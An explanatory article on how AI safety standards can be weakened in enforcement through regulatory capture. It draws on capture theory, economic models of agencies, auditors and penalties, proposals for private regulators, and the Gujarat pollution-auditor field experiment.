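# Regulatory capture in AI safety standards: how adopted standards are weakened in enforcement

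## What regulatory capture is and where a standard can lose force

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest caused by industry influence on the people who make or apply the rules. Political scientists and economists have written about it since the 1950s, often in railways, airlines, broadcasting and medicines. The term spread in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) around 2023, as legislatures considered binding rules for general-purpose systems such as large language models.

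An AI safety standard is a written requirement that limits the harm an AI system may do. It can be an article of a statute, a technical norm from a standards body, or a developer's published commitment that the law requires it to keep. Standards are adopted publicly, but what follows happens mostly out of public view. Officials decide what the words mean, auditors or inspectors examine what companies do, and an authority decides whether a shortfall deserves a penalty. Companies take part in most of these steps, often for the good reason that nobody else has the information. As a result, a standard can have little effect even if its text never changes.

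The enforcement gap is the difference between what a standard requires and what regulators make companies do in practice. Capture can cause this gap, but so can a small budget, a change of government or a badly drafted clause, and these cases look much alike from outside.

### Two meanings of capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on American AI policy, defines capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and that industry actors brought about by influencing policymakers. The definition therefore excludes rules that fail without any company having pushed for the failure, as well as cases where companies lobby hard but the result serves the public. The study regards some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold.

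They also observe that most people who write about AI use the word more narrowly. The narrow sense dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry could use the state's power to coerce to obtain a subsidy, but the subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it, whereas barriers to entry would keep them out. Stigler therefore expected established firms to seek licences, quotas and other controls on entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its founding in 1938. In the AI version of this argument, large developers support a licensing scheme that smaller rivals cannot afford.

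Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His theory fits some periods better than others. Within a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if regulation exists to protect the firms it covers. Industry also opposed much of the new environmental and consumer legislation. An assessment published fifty years later in ProMarket (2021), the magazine of a research centre at Stigler's university, similarly concludes that industry opposes new regulation too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins.

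### Capture that weakens rules

When a safety standard loses force after adoption, companies gain from the rule's weakness, which is nearly the reverse of Stigler's case. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) widened the concept of capture to include this situation. It defines capture as the process or result by which regulation, "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly shifts away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. The word "application" matters most here because it extends the definition to rules whose text has not changed.

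Corrosive capture, the kind that weakens regulation, occurs when organised firms make regulation less stringent or less costly for themselves than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend, whether in drafting or in enforcement. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

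They also grade capture by the damage it does. Capture is weak when industry influence lowers the value of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new law and agency in place of the old. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η ≥ 0 the minimum net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if it reduces the net benefit below that minimum, so that B − K − C < η. For example, if B = 10, K = 4 and η = 1, capture is weak when C = 3 and strong when C = 6.

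Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Where it does occur, repeal makes sense if the rule only keeps competitors out. In strong corrosive capture, companies have weakened the regulation and repeal would remove what is left, so Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the framework with a binding one.

In cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's assumptions through common background, regular contact or regard for its status, and no bribe or bargain is needed. Engstrom (2013) describes the idea as a "creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasts it with the classic account, in which small groups with large stakes organise better than the public does. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prove, and it seems a natural worry for AI, where officials may have studied with the people they supervise and may admire them.

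### Carpenter's test for a charge of capture

Inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, as Stigler thought analysts could, can mislead, and one of his own examples shows why. In the early 1930s American states set different weight limits for trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. Stigler found looser limits in states where the average rail haul was long, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. His three explanatory variables (length of rail haul, number of farm trucks and quality of roads) together accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits on four-wheel trucks. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, later objected that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Legislatures that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same pattern of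 limits.

The objection applies to regulation in general, because every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always finds some. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that generations of studies have correlated official decisions with industry wishes without ruling out other explanations, such as an overlap between what the industry wants and what the public needs.

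Under Carpenter's stricter test, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest is, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

The account of the public interest must be falsifiable. This is difficult for AI in general, since Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for regulation in 17 interviews. An adopted safety standard makes it easier because its text and stated purpose provide a benchmark, although a critic can always reply that the legislature chose badly or that companies had already shaped the statute.

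Showing a shift requires a comparison, for instance between an early draft of official guidance and the final version. Capture is harder to show when an authority has been lenient from the start, because the statute is the only benchmark for its conduct.

Most accusations of capture lack evidence of intent and action. A famous letter shows how easily a suggestive document can be mistaken for proof. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railways as it aged. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records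 the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter. Finding out whether the commission sided with the railways requires looking at what it did.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard of proof will miss some real capture. A company that persuades a regulator by telephone leaves less evidence than one that files a brief. Cultural capture is the most likely to be missed, because they count it only if firms set out to shape regulators' outlook to the public's detriment. An official who comes to share the industry's view unprompted may do just as much harm but would not count as captured under their definition. They defend this tradeoff by arguing that false accusations of capture currently far outnumber missed cases.

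### What resembles capture

Understaffing is probably the most common innocent explanation for weak enforcement. An authority with only a few engineers will check few models and rely on what developers tell it, whatever its officials think of the developers. But understaffing can also be a sign of capture if companies lobbied to keep the authority small, and Wei and colleagues list a lack of agency funding among the possible outcomes of capture. The decisive evidence is then the history of the authority's budget.

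Political orders can have the same effect. A government that campaigned on lighter regulation and then tells an agency to enforce the rules less strictly is using its lawful authority, and voters can punish it. Moss and Carpenter cite a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer that found political appointees measurably changed the behaviour of the American mine safety regulator, beyond any influence of the industry. They also cite Christopher Carrigan's work on the Minerals Management Service, the former American regulator of offshore oil. Part of the pressure on that agency to favour the industry came from voters and from legislators who had given it potentially incompatible aims, although observers treat it as a model case of capture.

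If a statute covers only models above a certain size, an authority that ignores a dangerous smaller model is following the law. Companies may have pushed for that threshold, and this may have been capture of the legislature, but it happened before adoption and calls for a different remedy. Capture is harder to identify when a statute is ambiguous, because an official who picks the milder of two defensible readings has broken no rule.

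Regulators sometimes agree with industry because industry is right. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the American broadcast band, and scholars long saw the decision as a favour to established stations that feared competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Close relations can also help a regulator secure compliance and avoid unintended harm, so Reiss (2012) treats whether a particular relationship serves the public as an empirical question.

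People who oppose regulation also allege capture, and they nearly always mean Stigler's kind. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these charges from 2023, when companies and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spoke of capture in ways that seemed to suit their own interests. Some scholars with no company to protect also make the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case against AI-specific statutes, argues that large technology firms will shape any rules written for them and that general law on fraud, contract and injury is the safer instrument. This is a serious argument about whether to legislate, but it offers little help with a standard already in force. The likelier danger then is that companies soften the rule, and using "capture" as a slogan for repeal would suit the same companies. An accuser's interest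 does not make the accusation false, and Carpenter's test applies to it in the same way.

### Management-based regulation

How easily a standard can be weakened in enforcement depends on how it is written. If a rule prescribes a measure ("fit this valve") or a result ("emit no more than this"), an inspector can check the factory against the text. Management-based regulation instead requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan, so much of what the company must do is set out in a document it wrote itself.

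AI suits this approach for reasons that Coglianese and Crum (2025) give in *Leashes, not guardrails*. Fixed rules require a fairly stable class of products with well-understood faults. AI systems vary widely in design and purpose, and developers change them often and know far more about them than regulators do. A blunt prohibition can also fail. If a rule forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from postal codes. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests still make sense for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted car brake. For general-purpose models they prefer the flexible duty, provided that human oversight stays vigilant. They compare it to a dog's leash, which protects people only if someone keeps hold of it.

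Most AI risk-management standards are of this type. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks that lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, lists what a company's management system for AI must contain, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models take a similar approach in binding law. Under these laws, developers usually set out their approach in a safety framework, a published document that says which risks they test for, what thresholds they use, and what they will do when a model reaches them.

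The flexibility that makes such rules workable also makes them easy to weaken. A missing valve is clearly a breach, but whether a thin plan is one is open to dispute.

### The enforcement chain

Six steps lie between the text of a standard and its effect: interpretation, checking, detection, the decision to act, sanction and correction. An invented case shows what can happen at these steps. Suppose a statute requires developers to "mitigate severe risks adequately before release", and a small authority enforces it. Suppose also that developers breach the rule, as the legislators meant it, in 60 releases over several years.

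The standard is vaguely worded, so it can first lose force in interpretation. The authority drafts guidance and asks developers for comments because it lacks specialists. The final guidance limits "severe" to mass casualties, excludes early access for business customers from "release", and defines "adequately" as in accordance with the developer's own safety framework. Under these definitions, 30 of the 60 releases no longer count as breaches.

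Somebody must then check the other 30. The authority cannot test models itself, so it relies on delegated oversight, in which the company's own staff, or a body the company pays, do part of the checking. Here the developer chooses an auditor to do it. The authority requires an audit only for flagship models, so 20 of the 30 releases get one.

An audit can take place without detecting anything. This auditor reads the developer's summary of its tests and interviews the safety team, but runs no tests of its own. It finds the breach in 10 cases.

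The authority opens proceedings on 6 of the 10 established breaches and closes the other 4 after friendly conversations in which the developers promise improvements. It has respectable reasons for closing them, since staff time is short, the developers have been cooperative, and losing a court case would set a bad precedent.

The developers' lawyers dispute what "adequately" means at the sanction step. The authority settles half of the cases without a finding, and three end in a fine or a binding order.

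Correction is the last step and the only one that protects anybody. Two of the three developers strengthen their safeguards. The third pays its fine but does not change its procedures, because a newer model has already replaced the one at issue.

The 60 breaches have led to only two corrections, even though the legislature has not changed the standard's wording and no step lost more than half of the cases that reached it. Because losses multiply from step to step, a series of ordinary concessions can weaken a standard nearly as much as an open refusal to enforce it, while an official at any one step sees only a modest shortfall.

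Whether this is capture depends on facts beyond these numbers, and the answer may differ from step to step. Suppose the first draft of the guidance had counted early access for business customers as release, the developers had jointly asked the authority to drop that provision, and the final text had adopted their wording over the objections of the authority's own engineers. Given the legislators' stated purpose, that would come close to meeting Carpenter's test for the interpretation step. The 10 unaudited releases might instead be the result of a budget that the legislature set when money was short, without any company asking for it. The settlements could be capture or not, depending on whether the authority had been swayed by long contact with the developers or had feared losing in court.

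## Economic models of weak enforcement

An agency can enforce a standard weakly even if nobody bribes its officials. Economists have built several models of how this happens, which differ in their assumptions about what officials want and how much of the agency's work the legislature can see. Because these models describe incentives rather than events, they cannot prove that industry has captured a particular agency, but they can help an investigator decide which facts to look for.

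### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Stigler used the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why small groups organise better than the public. Members of a small group each have a large share of what is at stake, which gives them a reason to spend money on the outcome, while in a large group the shares are so small that most people do nothing.

Suppose a lenient reading of a testing rule saves five developers $40 million each and exposes 100 million people to an expected loss of $4 each. The developers gain $200 million and the public loses $400 million, so society is worse off overall. But each developer will pay lawyers and engineers to argue for the lenient reading, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $4. The agency therefore receives five expert submissions for the lenient reading and perhaps one, from a charity, against it.

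Stigler treated regulation as a market where officials supply decisions to interest groups in exchange for votes and money. Taken strictly, this means that the best-organised industry should nearly always win. Laffont and Tirole (1988) recount in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that the rise of consumer groups and the regulatory experience of the 1970s pushed economists towards a broader view, in which officials weigh competing interests and sometimes decide against business.

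The economist Sam Peltzman gave this broader view a mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support and sets the price that an industry may charge. Call the price P, the industry's profit π and the regulator's support M. Support falls when P rises, because customers resent it, and grows with π, because a prosperous industry can reward its friends. The regulator raises the price until the two effects balance:

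M_π × (dπ/dP) = −M_P

M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, dπ/dP is the profit gained from raising the price by a dollar, and M_P is the direct effect of that price increase on support, which is negative. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the level the regulator chooses. The regulator thus sets the price below the one a monopolist would choose, giving the industry only part of what it wants.

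The same reasoning applies to safety if strictness of enforcement replaces price. A support-seeking regulator enforces up to the point where further strictness would lose it more support from companies than it would gain from the public. This point may not match what the standard requires. Enforcement should tighten after a fatal accident, when the public is paying attention, and loosen as people forget.

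That pattern is easy to look for but hard to interpret, because a regulator who cared only about safety might also tighten enforcement after an accident that revealed a danger. Carpenter's objection to Stigler's truck data therefore applies here too. Peltzman also assumed that everyone knows the relevant facts, such as the industry's costs. An AI authority often learns the facts from the developer it supervises, and Peltzman's model leaves out what officials do with information that nobody else has.

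### An agency that can hide what it learns

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model centres on private information. They designed it to explain the regulation of monopolies such as electricity companies, so it deals with costs and prices, but its logic applies to any agency that knows more than the legislature it serves.

The model has three levels: a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm produces a quantity q at a total cost C = (β − e)q, where β measures how costly its technology is. β is low (an efficient firm) with probability ν and high (an inefficient firm) with probability 1 − ν, and the difference between the two values is Δβ. The firm's managers can cut costs through effort e, which burdens them by an amount ψ(e) that rises at an increasing rate. Congress covers the firm's costs, keeps its revenue and pays it an additional transfer t. The firm's net gain, which economists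 call its rent, is U = t − ψ(e), and Congress must keep the rent at or above zero.

Congress can see the firm's costs but not β or e, so it cannot tell good technology from hard work. An efficient firm can exploit this by posing as an inefficient one. It reaches the same cost with Δβ less effort and pockets the difference:

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

In this formula, e is the effort that Congress asks of a firm it believes to be inefficient. If ψ(e) = e²/2, Δβ = 2 and e = 6, the firm collects a transfer of 18 for effort whose disutility to its managers is only 8, so its rent is 10.

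The agency's job is to learn the true β. It succeeds with probability z and otherwise learns nothing. It then reports to Congress. Laffont and Tirole assume that its evidence is hard, meaning the agency can conceal a finding by claiming that it found nothing, but cannot invent one. If the agency finds that the firm is inefficient, the firm earns no rent either way, so it does not care what the agency reports. If the agency finds that the firm is efficient, a truthful report reduces the firm's rent from Φ(e) to zero, so the firm will pay the agency to conceal the finding.

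Paying for silence is wasteful. To give the agency something worth $1, the firm must spend $(1 + λ_f), where λ_f ≥ 0 stands for the friction in the exchange, such as the risk of prosecution or an official's preference for cash over expensive dinners. Let s₁ be the agency's income when it reports an efficient firm, s₀ its income when it reports that it found nothing, and s* the lowest income for which it will work at all. The agency tells the truth if

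(1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

The left side is what the firm would have to spend to make up for the income the agency loses by keeping quiet. The right side is what silence is worth to the firm. Congress has no reason to pay more than necessary, so it sets s₀ = s* and s₁ = s* + Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f). If the rent Φ(e) is 10 and λ_f = 1, Congress must pay the agency a reward of 5 for disclosure.

Rewards cost tax money, however, and taxes distort the economy, so each public dollar costs society 1 + λ dollars. Congress therefore chooses e to maximise

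z·W_FI + (1 − z)·W_AI(e) − zνλ·Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f)

where W_FI is social welfare when Congress knows β and W_AI(e) is welfare when it does not. The last term is the expected social cost of the rewards. Congress can shrink it by asking for less effort from a firm that claims to be inefficient when the agency has reported nothing. In the illustration, lowering e from 6 to 4 reduces the rent from 10 to 6 and the necessary reward from 5 to 3. The price of doing so is that a genuinely inefficient firm makes less effort to cut costs and its customers pay more.

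In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature that fears collusion between an agency and interest groups can reward the agency for disclosing information or make decisions depend less on what it discloses. The second option reduces the agency's discretion, which they measure by how strongly decisions depend on its reports. They summarise it as reducing the stakes that interest groups have in regulation.

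No bribes change hands in the model's solution, because Congress makes collusion unprofitable. Preventing capture may therefore require weaker rules, and the absence of corruption does not show that the threat of capture is harmless. Laffont and Tirole consider outright bribes uncommon and list other ways to reward an agency, including friendship, restraint in public criticism, campaign money for politicians who influence the agency, and the prospect of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may even prefer promising a job to making a hidden payment, because visibly hiring former regulators shows that the firm rewards leniency.

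A second invented case applies the condition to AI. Suppose an authority's testers discover a dangerous capability in a new model, and reporting it would cost the developer $50 million in delays. With λ_f = 1, the testers would need a reward of $25 million, which no civil service pays. The legislature could instead require the same basic safeguards for every model above a certain size, so that a bad test result adds only $1 million to the developer's costs. The reward would then fall to $500,000, but developers of harmless models would have to pay for safeguards they do not need. Management-based regulation tends to raise the required reward, because a company's costs depend heavily on what the authority learns about it and chooses to act on.

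Most agencies pay flat salaries, so s₁ equals s₀ and the left side of the condition is zero. On its own, the model then implies that officials would conceal every finding a company wanted hidden. They do not, so professional pride, fear of exposure or something else must make λ_f very large for many of them. The model does not determine how large, and it leaves out officials who report dangers because they see it as their job.

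The model also treats z as fixed by the agency's budget. A company that persuades the legislature to cut that budget never has to pay the agency to stay silent, because the agency has nothing to conceal. Congress in the model cares only about public welfare, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups also influence legislators.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

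Suppose now that the agency is entirely honest. Companies will still break a rule if breaking it pays. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of suffering it. Let G be a company's gain from a breach, F the penalty and p the probability that the company will have to pay it. The penalty deters the breach only if

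p × F > G

The probability p that a breach is penalized depends on every step between the breach and the penalty, so a regulator that finds a breach but settles it with an informal conversation does not raise p.

For a given gain from breaking a rule, a larger penalty F lowers the probability of punishment p needed to deter the violation. If F is $1 million and skipping a safety test earns a developer an extra $10 million, p would have to exceed 10, which is impossible, so even certain punishment would fail to deter. If F is 3% of a company's $20 billion turnover, or $600 million, and the gain is $50 million, p must exceed 50/600, or about 8.3%.

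Losses along the enforcement chain can keep the probability of a fine, p, below the 8.3% needed to deter a breach. In the earlier invented case, only three of 60 breaches ended in a fine or a binding order, so p was at most 5%. Even if all three had been fines of $600 million, the expected penalty would have been $30 million, against a gain of $50 million. The loss at the interpretation stage was decisive. If the guidance had kept all 60 releases within the standard and later steps had lost the same proportions of cases, six would have ended in a sanction. At that 10% probability, the expected penalty would have been $60 million, enough to deter the breach.

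Authorities also seldom have to impose the maximum fine. If the $600 million is a ceiling and the typical fine is a tenth of it, p must exceed 83% to deter a violation. The maximum fines in AI statutes are therefore a poor guide to deterrence until an authority has a record of fines.

Becker's condition assumes that the company knows the probability of punishment, p, and the penalty, F, cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Companies also fear bad publicity, lawsuits and orders to withdraw a product, and a fuller calculation would add these to F. The gain from breaking the rule, G, is hard to measure when a developer thinks releasing a model a month early could decide who leads the market. The condition also takes p as given, so it cannot explain why p is low.

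### The enforcement pyramid and third parties

Prosecuting every breach would raise p, but it is expensive and may turn cooperative companies into hostile ones. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that an agency should begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when a company fails to respond. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because the agency uses it most often. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. When the company starts to comply, the agency moves back down.

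The middle steps of the enforcement pyramid matter because an agency whose only penalty is closing a company will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. But if an agency can't close a company, the company can absorb the smaller penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite expected that an agency able to escalate as far as closure would seldom need to.

Enforcement by persuasion relies on repeated dealings. Suppose a company can gain 10 by evading a rule once, after which the agency treats it harshly and it loses 3 in every later period. If the company values each period at 80% of the one before, its future losses are worth 3 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 12, so it does better to cooperate. At 70%, they are worth 7, and it does better to evade. A developer that expects the next release to settle the competition may care little about how a regulator will treat it in three years, so persuasion will probably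 work badly on it.

Repeated dealings also create the conditions for capture, as Ayres and Braithwaite recognised. The same officials and managers meet for years, come to trust one another and exchange favours. An agency that persuades companies to comply and an agency that has given up enforcing may both have a record of many meetings and no fines, so outsiders cannot tell them apart without independently checking compliance.

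Their remedy, set out in a 1991 article and again in the book, is to admit a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. If the agency lets a breach pass, the group can go to court, so a company that wants leniency has to win over the group as well. Because a company might succeed in doing so, they wanted the position to be contestable, with other groups able to challenge and replace one that had grown too close to the company.

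Laffont and Tirole give a reason to doubt that adding an interest group always helps. They extend their model to include residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and can also reward the agency for withholding information. An uninformed Congress orders less output, which benefits the residents, and leaves the firm a rent. Both groups therefore want the agency to hide what it knows, though in different circumstances. As the residents become better organised, the firm's rent rises, because their pressure adds to the firm's instead of cancelling it. This result assumes that the firm must stay open, and the residents' influence may well hurt the firm if Congress can close it.

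In Laffont and Tirole's model, consumers who want more output have no influence, because they benefit when Congress knows the truth and the only favour the agency can sell is withholding information from Congress. A footnote adds that better-organised consumers may improve matters if they act as watchdogs who bring information about the industry and check on the agency, which is the role Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. A third party's effect on enforcement therefore depends largely on whether it can find and publish facts that the agency would rather leave alone. For AI, such groups would need access to test results that developers treat as trade secrets or as dangerous to publish, and staff who can understand them. The theory does not show that such groups will exist.

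### Competing private regulators

A different proposal is meant to raise the chance of detection by paying specialists to do the checking. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers such a scheme would cover. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

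Under a proposal for regulatory markets, governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, either companies or non-profits, to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, whose contract would let it impose requirements and collect fines. Developers could choose their regulator and switch to another. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because each would lose its licence unless it showed the government that its methods met the required outcomes.

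One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Government experts would license testing companies based on a general principle, such as whether their tests justify high confidence that a model does not add to what non-state attackers can already do. The experts would make the requirement more specific as they learned. The testing companies would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark think public employees lack.

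*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers undergo yearly audits by a licensed private body and, in return, are protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models. Developers would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or deceitfully, and a private body that ignored breaches could lose its licence. The protection gives developers a strong reason to join, but it also raises the amount they would pay for a lenient certificate.

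*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay regulators. In its simulation, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies try out strategies and tend to imitate those that earn more. A regulator can pay 1 unit more to be high-quality, which lets it detect an unsafe company 60% of the time. Low-quality regulators detect nothing. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some do so only under a high-quality regulator.

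A bounty scheme, which pays a regulator g for each unsafe company it catches, fails because the conditional companies behave safely when the regulator is good. A good regulator therefore catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent on quality. A low-quality regulator also earns nothing, but it spends nothing. Regulators learn to be low-quality, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

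Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator g in advance and taking the payment back if an unsafe company gets past it, which they call a vigilant incentive. Facing conditional companies, a high-quality regulator now earns g − 1 and a low-quality one earns nothing, so quality pays if g is above 1. In general the condition is

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before any government payment and p_l is the chance that a low-quality regulator detects a breach. If a careless regulator caught half of all breaches by luck, the necessary payment would rise from 1 to 1.33. In the simulations, where g was 1.2, many regulators became high-quality but not all, since some grew complacent once companies were behaving safely.

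The model also shows a trade-off between detection and punishment that resembles Becker's. The fewer breaches regulators detect, the harsher the punishment must be. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could ban a large AI company, so they assume that a company caught acting unsafely must slow to half the speed of a safe one. They also count over-regulation as a harm. In their simulations, a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred unsafe conduct more completely, but it also punished risk-taking in cases where the model's measure of welfare favoured speed.

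Neither proposal works unless the government can find out what the private regulators missed. A vigilant incentive requires someone to discover the unsafe companies they failed to catch, and a licence requires someone to measure the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might "collaborate with those companies to cheat on government goals". Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of their model, but they warn that the reward for being first to market could outweigh anything the government pays. They also warn that a captured regulator could be worse than none because it gives false reassurance.

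Hadfield and Clark point out that if companies hired private regulators, a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to report one that was cheating. Bova and colleagues add that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators in a market. This last argument seems weak, since a company that can choose its regulator needs only one willing to overlook violations. Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. Reports from rival regulators would also achieve little unless the government acted on them.

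Laffont and Tirole's condition shows how hard collusion would be to prevent. A developer already pays its private regulator legally, so it can reward leniency with a higher fee or a renewed contract, and λ_f is close to zero. Suppose that the regulator's licence is worth $40 million in future profits, and that the government discovers a concealed breach 25% of the time and then revokes the licence. The regulator's expected loss from concealing a breach is $10 million. If the breach is worth $50 million to the developer, the two can easily agree on a payment, and could do so even if discovery were certain. At a 25% chance of discovery, the licence would have to be worth more than $200 million to prevent collusion. Competition makes collusion harder to prevent because it lowers fees and therefore the value of a licence.

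Frontier AI may not support much competition among regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market of several regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI. They also say that the scheme cannot make up for a government that lacks the will to regulate, and they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Financial rules relied on these private agencies' ratings, yet the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and no government body formally supervised them.

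## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

A company and the auditor it pays may both gain from a false report. Audit records alone cannot show how often auditors file false reports, because the records contain only what auditors chose to write. To find out, researchers need someone with no stake in the result to measure the same thing again. To learn whether a different arrangement would work better, they must also change how some companies are checked and leave the others alone. If they choose the companies at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the change is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. Economists have done this with pollution audits and inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, and have studied randomly assigned safety inspections in California.

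### The Gujarat auditor trial

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board supervises about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections had failed, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant hires and pays its own audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants, and send a report to the plant and the board.

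The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. Yet before the economist Esther Duflo and her co-workers began their trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the reports were unreliable. Industry had sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

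Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they changed the arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to undergo these audits, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four elements:

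- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, and the plant paid nothing directly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these backchecks could happen but not when.
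- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, and averaging the results across pollutants. A score of zero means that the auditor matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score means that the auditor reported less pollution than the engineers found.

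Late in the second year, the same colleges backchecked plants under the old system without warning the auditors or telling the board the results. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that leaves a boiler chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of the plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the backchecks found 56% of readings within the limits. The auditors falsely reported another 29% of all readings as within the limits, so they reported only about a third of the breaches that the backchecks found.

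The backchecks point to fraud because their readings did not cluster just under the limit, as the auditors' readings did. Clustering in the auditors' readings alone could mean that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law demanded, or that a captured regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the true readings would have clustered under the limit too. The backchecked plants under the old system were not a purely random sample, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the exact share of false passes across the whole market could differ somewhat.

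The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and reduced underreporting of pollution levels by nearly 70%. Some audit firms (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new system, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from honest firms joining it and dishonest ones avoiding it.

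Accounts of the trial differ on how complete the improvement was. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary by the research network that promotes such trials, says the new system eliminated the large bias in reporting. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article, writing that the treatment "did not end false reporting". Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

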